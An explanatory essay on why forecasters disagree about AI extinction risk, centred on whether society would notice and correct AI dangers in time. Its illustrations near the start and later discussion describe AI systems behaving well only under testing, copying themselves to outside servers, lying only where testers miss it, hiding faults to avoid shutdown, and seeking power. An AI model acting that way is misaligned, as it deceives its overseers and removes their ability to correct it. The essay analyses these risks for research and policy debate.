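# Beliefs about institutional course-correction as a source of disagreement on AI risk

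## What course-correction means and how it enters a risk estimate

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or something close to it. Many people who study the question now estimate the probability, and their estimates vary widely. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions and how accurate they are, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk to work on the question for eight weeks. They debated the same arguments, and by the end each side could summarize the other's case well, but they still disagreed. The median forecast of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% in the skeptic group.

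*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counts as unrecoverable if, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A disaster that killed half of humanity would not meet this definition if the survivors rebuilt, so a forecaster can give a very low probability of existential catastrophe and still expect a good deal of harm.

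Nine of the eleven skeptics were superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, nearly all on questions that close within two years. The concerned group consisted of domain experts, whom the organizers chose for their knowledge of AI or another risk rather than for a forecasting record. "Domain expert" is a loose label here, covering both AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who know the field well. Neither credential is more than a little evidence of who is right about 2100.

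One possible explanation for the gap is that the two sides disagree about how adequately society will respond to dangers from advanced AI. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as one of four main sources of the disagreement. Breaking this expectation into parts helps show how much of the gap it explains.

### The five steps of a correction

Course-correction means that society notices a danger and acts on it well enough and soon enough to prevent catastrophe. This takes five steps, any of which can fail.

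1. The danger shows itself. This fails if an AI model behaves well whenever it can tell that its developers are testing it, and misbehaves only in ordinary use, where nobody is looking closely.
2. People recognize it. An AI agent copies its own files to an outside server, and the engineers on duty, who have seen a great many odd bugs, log it as one more.
3. Someone with the power to act does so. A company's safety team understands exactly what the agent did and asks for a halt, but the chief executive refuses because a rival would get ahead.
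4. The action is adequate. A developer finds that its model lies and penalizes every lie that testers catch. The retrained model tells only the lies that testers miss.
5. The action comes in time. A legislature passes a sound law with a two-year grace period, and a company puts the dangerous system into service in the first year.

Several of these examples involve misalignment, which is an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difficulty of specifying what we want with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. They also make the well-known point that a system with almost any goal has a reason to keep running, since it cannot reach the goal once someone has switched it off. A capable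 misaligned system might therefore hide its faults from inspectors, which a faulty bridge does not do. Course-correction also has to deal with people who deliberately use AI to do harm, such as by designing a pathogen, where the obstacles are the more familiar ones of policing and access.

Many groups could correct course. Developers can retain the option to retrain a model, withdraw it or decline to build the next one. Governments can require tests, license development or forbid it. Courts can award damages after an accident, which gives companies a reason to prevent the next one, and insurers can refuse to cover a product they think unsafe. The public can vote, protest and stop buying. These groups can partly make up for one another's inaction, since a regulator may act when a chief executive will not. But a regulator cannot act on a danger that the developer has not disclosed, so the early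 steps often depend on the developer alone.

Much of the hope for course-correction rests on warning shots. A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic, either by causing limited harm or by being a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists candidates including a small-scale disaster, an AI system that slowly accumulates resources on its own, and one that attempts some misaligned action and fails. The agenda leaves open how a warning shot leads to useful change. This is a fair question, because a warning shot achieves the first step and perhaps the second, but does not guarantee the other three.

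*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) illustrates why predicting that everyone will see a danger is different from predicting that everyone will stop. It presents a game-theoretic model of companies or states racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, a disaster harms the leader and the follower equally. Each racer compares the payoff of going first with the payoff of following, so a harm that is the same in both cases doesn't affect its choice. A warning shot can therefore convince everyone that disaster would be worse than they had thought without changing what they do. If a racer believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning even gives it a reason to hurry. Behavior in the model would change after a shock severe enough to make governments and companies impose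 new costs from outside, such as legal liability. These results depend on the assumption that the runner-up gets next to nothing. If the runner-up gets more, a racer gives up less by being cautious.

### From the belief to the number

In its simplest form the arithmetic has two terms. The risk is the chance that someone builds dangerous systems, multiplied by the chance that course-correction then fails. (Real estimates have more terms, for instance whether an uncorrected system would be able to kill everyone. Here every failure of correction ends in existential catastrophe.)

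Suppose that Ann and Ben both think there is a 30% chance that dangerous systems will be built. Ann thinks correction has a 99.5% chance of succeeding, so her risk estimate is 30% of 0.5%, or 0.15%. Ben thinks it has a 30% chance, so his is 30% of 70%, or 21%. These estimates are close to the medians of the skeptic and concerned groups. Since Ann and Ben disagree only about course-correction, that disagreement alone could produce the whole gap between the groups.

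It need not, however. Carol and David arrive at roughly Ann's figure by other routes.

| | Chance that someone builds dangerous systems | Chance that correction succeeds | Estimate of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 30% | 99.5% | 0.15% |
| Ben | 30% | 30% | 21% |
| Carol | 3% | 95% | 0.15% |
| David | 0.2% | 30% | 0.14% |

David is as pessimistic as Ben about society's ability to correct course, but he doubts that the danger will arise. Nobody could distinguish Ann, Carol and David by their final estimates alone, so the role of course-correction in the real disagreement about AI risk is an empirical question.

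The share of Carol's disagreement with Ben that comes from course-correction depends on how the disagreement is measured. Ben thinks a failure to correct course is 14 times as likely as Carol does (70% against 5%) and dangerous systems 10 times as likely, which together make his risk estimate 140 times hers. Measured in ratios, course-correction therefore explains somewhat more than half of the disagreement. In percentage points, the answer depends on who changes their mind. If Ben adopted Carol's view of society, his estimate would fall from 21% to 1.5%, nearly closing the gap. If Carol adopted Ben's, hers would rise only to about 2%, leaving a gap of some 19 points. Anyone who attributes a share of the disagreement to course-correction has to specify which of these measures they are using.

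Ann's claim is also stronger than it may look. If all five steps must succeed, and each is equally likely to succeed given that the earlier ones did, her overall figure of 99.5% requires about 99.9% at each step, while Ben's 30% requires about 79%. Ben may therefore think that society usually succeeds at each step and still estimate a one-in-five chance of catastrophe.

Ann can reasonably reply that society gets more than one try. Dangers may first appear in weak systems and do limited harm, and if people miss the first signs there will be others. With a 30% chance of success on each attempt, fifteen independent attempts would bring the overall chance to 99.5%. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent. If one fails because companies are racing each other, the next will probably fail for the same reason. Ann is also assuming that society will notice and survive the early failures, so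 her argument depends heavily on how gradually AI improves and on whether the systems are hiding anything.

People do not always include course-correction as a separate term in their estimates. One member of the concerned group in the 2023 study lowered their estimate from 21% to 18%, partly after thinking harder about regulation, which had played little part in their original forecast. Others may count course-correction twice. Someone who thinks dangerous systems are unlikely to be built may already be assuming that developers will notice the problem and hold back, which is course-correction at an earlier stage.

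### Three claims that sound alike

People discussing course-correction tend to conflate the claims that society will respond, that the response will be enough, and that no response will be needed.

That society will respond is the weakest of them, and hardly anybody denies it. It is difficult to imagine AI systems doing serious and visible damage without some government passing some law. Ben can grant all of this. The claim that the response will suffice is much stronger, since it covers the adequacy of the action and its timing as well as the fact of it. Swoboda and colleagues quote Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who in 2016 answered a question about AI causing human extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" People would then turn the computers off, he suggested. The remark goes from noticing to a complete remedy in two sentences, and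 the hard part lies in between: whether the people who notice could still switch the system off by then. (By 2023 Schmidt was himself warning of an existential risk from AI, though his worry was malicious use.)

A person can believe that no response will be needed without holding any view about institutions. They may think that AI systems will rarely acquire goals that threaten anyone, or that killing every human is nearly impossible physically because so many live in remote places. Skeptics in the 2023 study made arguments like these, and also argued that regulators are usually effective. Both kinds of argument lower the risk estimate, but only the one about regulators reflects trust in society.

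Even the people who study the disagreement can find it hard to tell whether skeptics think no response will be needed this century or think the response will suffice. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with one of the study's researchers, Luisa Rodriguez remarks that people who are not worried often sound to her as if they trust safety work or governance to go well. But the skeptics' forecasts over longer periods suggested to her that they expected things to take longer to go wrong. A belief that AI will advance slowly can support both views, since there may then be no danger to correct before 2100, and there is more time to correct one that does appear.

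### How to tell which belief matters

Conditional forecasts, which are probabilities that assume some other event does or does not happen, can separate these claims. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 20% and sees a 50% chance that the major powers will agree on compulsory safety tests by 2030. If her forecast with an agreement is 12%, her forecast without one must be 28%, because the two average to 20%. The eight-point shift in either direction measures how much the agreement matters to her forecast.

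We can ask the four people in the table the same kind of question: what is the risk if course-correction fails completely? Ann, Carol and David, whose original estimates looked the same, now give different answers. Ann's estimate rises from 0.15% to 30%, which matches Ben's. Carol's rises to 3%, and David's rises only slightly, to 0.2%.

For Ann, course-correction is what forecasters call a crux. A crux is usually a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main issue. Rosenberg and colleagues used a narrower sense, weighting the size of the change by how likely each answer is, a quantity known as the value of information. By that measure, an event that would horrify a forecaster is a poor crux if she thinks it almost impossible. Two people can also share a crux without it explaining why they disagree. Both might change their forecasts a great deal if they learned that governments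 cannot control AI, yet hold the same opinion today about whether governments can. A belief explains a gap between two people's forecasts only if they differ about it and that difference affects their estimates.

The reasons behind a forecaster's risk estimate determine which evidence should change it. If most skeptics resemble Ann, they should watch how governments and companies handle AI incidents and how earlier societies treated warnings about other technologies. A series of ignored warnings should raise their estimates sharply. The same series should barely change the estimate of someone like David, who would need evidence about AI systems themselves, such as an experiment in which a capable system pursues dangerous goals that nobody gave it. A concerned forecaster like Ben, who already expects institutions to fail most of the time, would learn little from another failure but a good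 deal from a prompt and effective correction.

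## Arguments over whether dangers would be noticed and fixed in time

Many people expect that society will get a chance to intervene before AI causes a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and count it among the three most popular arguments against the idea that AI poses an existential risk. Among people who have argued about it in detail, some doubt that there would be visible signs that a system was dangerous, while others expect plenty of warning but doubt that anyone would do enough in response.

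### Noticing the danger

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student working on AI safety at UC Berkeley, made a detailed case for optimism in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* in August 2019. He guessed there was a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if those who worry most about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. He called the figure extremely rough, and it left out deliberate misuse of AI.

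Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. If it does, systems will cause smaller failures before any system causes extinction, and researchers will learn from them. He also thought that deception, the most important kind of failure, would show up early. Nearly every route to extinction involves deception, because people would switch off a system that had bad goals and didn't hide them. Shah said he would be very surprised if a system deceived everyone well enough to kill them before anyone had caught an earlier system trying to deceive people, presumably because systems will attempt deception before they are good at it.

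One of the interviewers, Asya Bergal, suggested that researchers might mistake a clumsy deception for an ordinary malfunction. Shah thought that engineers who found a system withholding information would want to know why, but he admitted that he had no particular argument against her suggestion. He also expected more capable systems to be easier to inspect, because they would come to use many of the same concepts as people. For example, an inspector might one day find a component inside a neural network that responds whenever one person in a conversation is trying to deceive the other. Shah said this point was a lot sketchier than his first.

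Part of Shah's prediction has since come true, because warnings of the kind he had in mind have appeared before any catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are skeptical of catastrophic AI risk, noted that leading AI models had already shown some deceptive behavior. This supports Shah's view that dangers will become apparent early, although the deceptions that researchers catch may not resemble the ones they miss.

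Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued in 2022 that warnings may become rarer as systems become more capable. A system that can predict which behavior would lead people to retrain it or shut it down will make fewer of the mistakes that reveal it is dangerous. Carlsmith acknowledges that detection methods may also improve, so the number of warnings could rise or fall.

He also points out that developers have little reason to deploy an obviously misbehaving system, because it would be of little use to anyone. The systems to worry about are those that perform well in testing. Suppose that developers build 100 systems and ten are misaligned, eight of them clumsy and two careful enough to pass testing. Removing the eight that testing catches lowers the share of misaligned systems from 10% to about 2%, but the same kind of testing can't catch the remaining two. If the next ten misaligned systems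 are more capable, so that only two are clumsy and eight are careful, the developers will find fewer faults and could easily conclude that their systems had become safer.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that people will catch the obvious failures. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They regard deception as a "mere engineering problem", though an important one. AI can help people detect it, and inspectors can look inside the system they are checking. These are real advantages, but engineers still may not solve the problem in time. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Carlsmith about whether AI systems will get better at hiding faults faster than people get better at finding them.

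Some dangers might not involve deception. Shah thought people might gradually hand the economy over to AI systems that did the work better, until humans had little say in what happened. This may go wrong without any single event that could serve as a warning shot.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that people would agree on what signs of danger meant, even if the signs were clear. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he describes a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Latané and Darley, who asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky explains that nobody wants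 to look panicky, so people try to appear calm while they check how others are reacting. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky predicts that nothing short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will have this effect. When a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, and they are often right. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence. People building a technology can also misjudge how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and the two made their first powered flight in 1903.

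Yudkowsky's argument is about whether people will agree that AGI is near. He was answering those who wanted to wait for a sign before starting work on safety, and was not discussing what would happen after an AI system hurt people. His argument extends to harmful incidents only where the cause is open to dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transportation with social media. Investigators can usually trace a crash to a faulty vehicle, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately, whereas research on the harms of social media remains contested and regulators have been slow to act. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media. The cause would probably be clear if an AI system emptied a bank's accounts, but researchers might still be arguing decades later about whether one had made millions of people slightly worse at judging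 evidence.

Yudkowsky's prediction has held up in part. He expected the heads of major AI research groups to keep publishing articles against worrying about the destruction of humanity until very near the end. But by 2023, Swoboda and colleagues report, technology executives were signing a public statement on existential risk alongside academics and politicians. By then, people could evidently raise the subject without looking foolish. Experts still disagree about how to interpret AI's progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents, and they conclude that AI cannot yet do open-ended AI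 research. Others think, based on the same agents' progress on checkable tasks, that AI will soon automate the field.

However, society may not need everyone to agree. The students who were alone in the smoke usually acted, and a regulator with clear authority can likewise act once it has convinced itself. Companies in a race are more like the students in groups, since each may want to slow down but still wait for the others to do so first.

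The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed watching for particular advances that would show AGI was approaching, which he compares to canaries in a coal mine. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a forum post, replies that this works only if the canaries collapse well before AGI arrives.

### Acting on a warning

In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), Stefan Schubert argues that people who predict disasters often forget that others will try to prevent them, a mistake he calls sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a revolution, forecasts of environmental collapse, and the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000 (Y2K).

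He suggests two causes: it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will respond to it, and people often fail to distinguish predictions from warnings. Someone who says "this bridge will collapse" may be making a prediction they would bet on, or may be warning that it will collapse unless somebody repairs it. Anyone who hears the warning as a prediction will find it too pessimistic once the repairs are done.

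People who want the bridge repaired have a reason to leave unclear whether they are predicting a collapse or only saying what would happen without repairs. Most listeners assume that somebody will fix the bridge, so a conditional warning is easy to ignore. A flat prediction of collapse is more alarming and may be self-defeating, meaning that it prompts the repair that makes it false.

Forecasts like this can be impossible to get right. Suppose that the risk of a catastrophe is 30% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and that they act only when forecasters announce a risk above 10%. If the forecasters announce 30%, governments act and the true risk is 2%. If they announce 2%, nobody acts and the true risk is 30%. Any single number they announce will be inaccurate. (If governments instead did a little more each time the forecast went up, some number would be accurate when announced.)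 *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends making conditional predictions instead. The forecasters can say that the risk is 2% if governments act and 30% if they don't.

If concerned people were giving warnings while skeptics were giving predictions, some of the gap between them would be a misunderstanding. The 2023 study contains slight evidence for this, because the concerned forecaster who had at first given regulation little thought lowered their estimate after reconsidering, but only by three percentage points. To bring the concerned group's median down to the skeptics', the responses its members overlooked would have to remove more than 99% of the risk. Sleepwalk bias may explain a few percentage points of the gap, but probably not most of it.

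Schubert thought the bias was one reason to worry somewhat less, though other reasons might outweigh it, and he did not claim that people never sleepwalk into disaster. He noted that people who study existential risk could already have corrected for the bias, or even overcorrected. Commenters replied with cases where people had wrongly assumed that somebody would step in, including the First World War, the Titanic and the 2008 financial crisis. Other biases could make people worry too little. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, gives an overview of those he expected to impair judgments about AI.

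After reading the comments, Schubert added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The catastrophe may arrive too fast for anyone to react. It may be hard to observe, or so remote that people attend to more immediate concerns. The people who could prevent it may be in conflict, or may each leave the work to others. The problem may also be technically harder than they thought. A concerned forecaster could say that AI meets all of these conditions, while a skeptic would dispute most of them. How much to correct for sleepwalk bias therefore depends on questions they already disagree about, which limits its use in deciding who is right about AI.

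Yudkowsky thinks institutions that are failing badly now will keep failing after a warning, which he calls the law of continued failure. If a country is incompetent enough to protect every bank account with a nine-digit number stored as plain text, he says, it is not competent enough to fix the problem after a hundred million of those numbers leak. An institution that could respond well to the leak would mostly have avoided the mistake.

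That seems right when an institution learns nothing new from a disaster. But a disaster can give officials information they lacked, or persuade enough voters to defeat an industry's lobbyists. Narayanan and Kapoor list American industries that once competed by neglecting safety, including steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation, and say that regulation ended this kind of competition. These industries improved even though they had been failing badly and obviously, but Yudkowsky could fairly reply that they had decades to do so.

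In early 2021, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, urged people concerned about AI to work on pandemic policy first, as practice. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), he argues that governments failed to act on the lessons of the pandemic. It had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet they had not banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more transmissible or dangerous in order to study them. Soares considers AI a harder problem because companies have an enormous financial interest in it, while few people had one in gain-of-function research, and because the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He concludes that if governments could not deal with the easier problem after such a clear warning, they will not deal with AI after a warning shot.

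Soares considers two replies. The first is that AI may go well with only modest help from governments, so their failures would matter less. The second is that the people who gave good advice on pandemics may have been too junior, and may have more influence in twenty years. Soares has some sympathy with the second reply but doubts that good advisers make much difference. He says anyone who relies on it has to explain why sensible voices would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

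Commenters gave examples of governments acting firmly on threats, such as the response to Y2K, asteroid tracking, and the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. One commenter suggested that governments respond better when a danger could affect the decision-makers personally, when the harm is sudden, and when they already have a workable response. Another, who worked in the UK during the pandemic, had found policy easy to influence. A defender of Soares answered that AI is harder than anything governments have dealt with before, so matching their best past performance would not be enough.

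How much the pandemic should change someone's view of governments depends on how surprising the lack of a ban was. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that governments are or aren't capable of responding sensibly to a clear warning about a dangerous technology. If they expected capable governments to ban the research with 90% probability and incapable ones with 5%, the absence of a ban should reduce their confidence in governments from 50% to about 10%. But if they thought even capable governments had only a 30% chance of banning it, since the origin of the virus was in dispute and few voters had heard of the research, their confidence should fall only to about 42%. Soares evidently thinks that a competent world would very probably have acted.

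The pandemic also differs from an AI warning shot because it showed that pandemics are dangerous without showing that gain-of-function research had caused one. If an AI system broke out of a test and did serious damage, investigators could probably identify the system and the company that built it. Regulators would then have a clear target, and only a handful of companies build the most capable systems. A small research field with weak defenders may also escape regulation because it gets little attention, whereas AI already gets a lot.

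Soares is right that money makes AI harder to restrain. A commenter quotes Yudkowsky contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, which did not produce streams of gold that turned deadly past some unknown level of output. AI systems bring in more revenue as they become more capable, so the incentive to continue grows with the risk.

Soares was also judging the response after only two years. One commenter noted that people who campaign for major legislation expect it to take six to ten years. In May 2025 a US executive order paused federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, though it came five years after the pandemic began and fell well short of the worldwide ban Soares had in mind. The pandemic is good evidence that a disaster does not quickly lead governments to restrict related research, but much weaker evidence that they would do nothing after an AI disaster with a known cause.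 A warning shot might also persuade the leading companies to slow down without government action.

### Fixing the fault in time

Shah expected researchers to find and fix the underlying cause of a failure, though he knew that others in the field expected them to patch the visible symptom and redeploy the system. As evidence for his view, he cited the large amount of work on fairness that researchers began after someone noticed that AI systems were treating people unfairly. Developers kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm.

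The example shows that researchers will work on a problem once they know about it, but not that they solved it. The systems also stayed in use, which would be a bad decision to repeat if the fault could cause a catastrophe. A patch is tempting because it takes little effort and appears to work. Carlsmith makes the related point that attention to a problem does not guarantee a solution. Researchers might take a warning very seriously, work hard for several years and still not know how to build a system they could trust.

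Warning shots can also draw attention to the wrong danger. National security officials would probably react more strongly to someone using AI to attack a power grid than to a system that lied to its testers. They might respond by keeping powerful models away from hostile users, which would be sensible but would do nothing about a misaligned system run by a responsible company.

Even people who know the correct solution may not use it if doing so would let competitors overtake them. Shah was skeptical of this because, although a country can gain from threatening its enemy with nuclear weapons, nobody gains from an AI system that kills everyone, including its developers. He also doubted that one side would win the race at a particular moment, since he expected the balance of power to shift gradually. Even if the United States and China each believed that whoever built AGI first would win everything,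 he thought the prospect of extinction would make both more careful.

But the fear of extinction gives a company a reason to hold back only if holding back makes extinction less likely. If its rivals would build the same dangerous system a month later, the company would give up its lead and hardly reduce the risk. Shah's argument is much stronger if rivals would slow down too, or if the company's own system is the main danger, because holding back is then clearly in the company's interest.

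Carlsmith adds that the risk grows with the number of developers. If 20 developers each accept an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 18%, even though each may regard its own 1% as reasonable. The developers who go ahead will also tend to be those who most underestimate the danger, so the industry's average level of caution offers little reassurance. People have often risked their lives for glory or national strength, so it is unsafe to assume that nobody would take such a gamble.

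Companies also have strong incentives to avoid accidents. Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft cost the company around $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. Pharmaceutical companies compete fiercely without abandoning safety, and he leaves open whether AI companies will do the same.

Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can usually stop companies from competing at the expense of safety, because it makes them pay for the harm they cause. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads its competitors on safety. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse safety results, after which it lost its license and was due to close in 2025. Uber had a notoriously lax safety culture and had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla has also been aggressive and was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny when they wrote.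 Four companies are a small sample, but regulators clearly had the power to punish an unsafe one.

The example also shows that this kind of correction requires accidents that society survives and that people can see and trace to those responsible. Nobody could correct a company's behavior after an existential catastrophe, so regulation has to begin in response to smaller failures. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore depends on much the same assumption as Shah's.

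They make a similar argument about countries. If a country uses unsafe AI systems, most of the accidents will happen there, so it has little reason to compete by lowering its standards. They compare this to nuclear power, where fear of local accidents led to a backlash in many countries. But they exclude military AI from their analysis and treat the escape of a system as a misalignment risk. Harm is most likely to cross borders in these cases, so the comparison offers little reassurance about them.

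All of this takes time, and the amount available depends on how quickly AI improves. This mattered most to Shah. He imagined AI going from twice as capable as a human to three times and then four times as capable, with opportunities to correct mistakes along the way. If AI instead went from below human level to 10,000 times human level in a week, he put the chance of catastrophe at 70% or perhaps more.

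Together with his overall estimate, this implies that Shah thought a sudden jump was unlikely. If a jump carries a 70% risk and the total risk is 10%, the chance of a jump is at most one in seven, and it is that high only if gradual progress carries no risk. Someone who agreed with Shah about everything except the chance of a jump, and put it at one in two, would estimate the total risk at 35% or more. A disagreement about the speed of progress can therefore look much like a disagreement about trust in society.

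Shah stressed that gradual progress can still be fast in calendar time. A developer can retrain a model in weeks, and so might be able to correct its mistakes even if capabilities advanced a step every few months. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law could not keep up with that pace. People who rely on developers to fix problems can therefore accept much faster progress than people who rely on governments.

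By 2023, when Shah worked at the AI company DeepMind, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* placed him "somewhere in the middle" of the debate. He was troubled by the ways things could go wrong, but had not found very strong reasons to expect a terrible outcome.

### Resilience as an answer to late or failed correction

Narayanan and Kapoor want society to build resilience, which at its simplest is a system's capacity to deal with harm. This involves acting before anything goes wrong so that mistakes do less damage. They do not assume that society will predict every danger or catch every faulty system. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say institutions will have to adapt quickly to effects that nobody can foresee.

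They would place most defenses outside the AI model, at the points where it could do harm. A model cannot determine whether a persuasive email is for marketing or for fraud, but an email filter can check for suspicious patterns. Suppliers can screen orders for materials needed to make a biological weapon. Computer systems can limit each program to the access it needs and halt automatically when something passes a safety threshold. These defenses work much the same way against criminals and misaligned AI systems. Society might therefore block an attack without noticing that the system was misaligned, which would make the early steps of course-correction less important.

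They also support measures that would help people notice and respond to problems, such as requirements to report harmful incidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They favor competition and openly available AI models, so that defenders have good tools and no single company becomes too powerful. They acknowledge that open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control if one were ever built, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

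Nobody could recover from extinction, so resilience helps against it only if defenses stop the harm first. Whether they can depends on how capable the attacker is. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI systems to become much more capable than people working with AI, and they think we can prevent systems from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. Much of their confidence therefore comes from beliefs about AI and would remain even if they lost some faith in institutions. They also reject numerical estimates of AI risk as having no sound basis, so we cannot put a number on how much each belief contributes.

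*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and argues that better governance and progress on alignment are urgent. Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that institutions would succeed automatically, as their discussion of social media shows. Still, in slides presenting the essay, Narayanan wrote of preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

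In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues put more emphasis on the need for serious institutional reform. They describe institutions as an important source of stability, and resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks. They criticize people who expect superintelligence to sweep institutions aside, among whom they count many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics. They also criticize people who want to preserve institutions as they are. For example, clinical trials may limit how quickly AI can improve medicine, and Kapoor and colleagues want to ask whether trials could be faster instead of treating the delay as permanent.

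This optimism is more conditional than Shah's. He expected researchers to notice and correct failures more or less by default, while Kapoor and colleagues think society can manage if it reforms its institutions and builds better defenses. Those reforms could take many years, so their position depends on AI's effects on society lagging well behind its capabilities, which they expect because people and organizations change slowly. A concerned forecaster might accept every proposal and still expect the reforms to come too late.

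### Which assumptions could be tested

Carlsmith and Shah disagree about whether people will catch deceptive systems, which is a factual question. Researchers could train a model to have a hidden fault and give it to inspectors who do not know what the fault is. Repeating this with more capable models could show whether the inspectors were getting better or worse at finding it. The test would be imperfect, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that a system was hiding for reasons of its own.

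Outside testers can also check whether developers fix causes or only symptoms. After a company says it has corrected a fault, they can look for the same behavior in situations the company did not test. Shah said that studies of how AI researchers deal with problems, or of how people handled earlier technologies, could change his mind about whether the field would correct its mistakes by default. He considered this an important crux between himself and others. How companies have handled AI incidents since 2023 is the kind of evidence he was asking for.

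We can test whether corrections come in time by comparing how long companies or regulators take to respond to an incident with how much AI improves in the meantime. The response time should include the wait until the response takes effect, which may be long after the first announcement. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest tracking how quickly people adopt new uses of AI, because very rapid adoption could leave regulators too far behind. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test repeatedly whether AI can do open-ended AI research, partly to get early warning of faster progress. Researchers could also study whether unsafe companies lose business in many industries, instead of relying on four makers of self-driving cars.

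Sleepwalk bias is harder to measure. One of Schubert's commenters pointed out that measuring it would require a representative sample of predicted disasters, which is difficult to assemble. Researchers could start with every disaster that major newspapers predicted in certain years and find out what happened in each case. They would have to separate the disasters that people prevented from those that were never going to happen, because a false alarm is not evidence about society's ability to correct course.

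No safe experiment can fully settle whether an AI system would behave differently once it had a real chance of taking power. Researchers can give a system a fake opportunity, but a capable system might detect that it was fake. Some of the disagreement is also about values. Two people could agree on how likely a system is to cause a disaster and how much good it would do, and still disagree about whether to keep using it while researchers look for a fix.

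## Estimates that split AI risk into steps

Some people estimate AI risk by splitting the path to catastrophe into premises, giving each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiplying the probabilities. If two people use the same premises, we can see which ones they disagree about.

### The six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied this method to one route to catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. The premises cover the period up to 2070.

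| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
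| Damage: systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. This definition is broader than the one Rosenberg and colleagues used, because it could include a world in which billions of people lived on under the control of AI systems.

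Carlsmith asks readers to treat the numbers as tentative. The lowest and highest probabilities he found reasonable for the premises gave totals of about 1% and about 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his own estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't publish new probabilities for the individual premises. A change to a single premise could have doubled the total only if the probability of alignment difficulty or disempowerment had risen from 40% to about 78%. Raising any other premise to 100% would have left the total below 8%.

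### Where course-correction enters

The trillion dollars of damage in the damage premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and would presumably serve as a warning. The disempowerment premise is that AI systems take over anyway, so most of the hope for correction after such a disaster lies in the 60% chance that this premise is false. Carlsmith imagines product recalls, new laws, international agreements and, after a frightening enough failure, worldwide bans that would once have seemed out of the question. He thinks such measures could well be enough.

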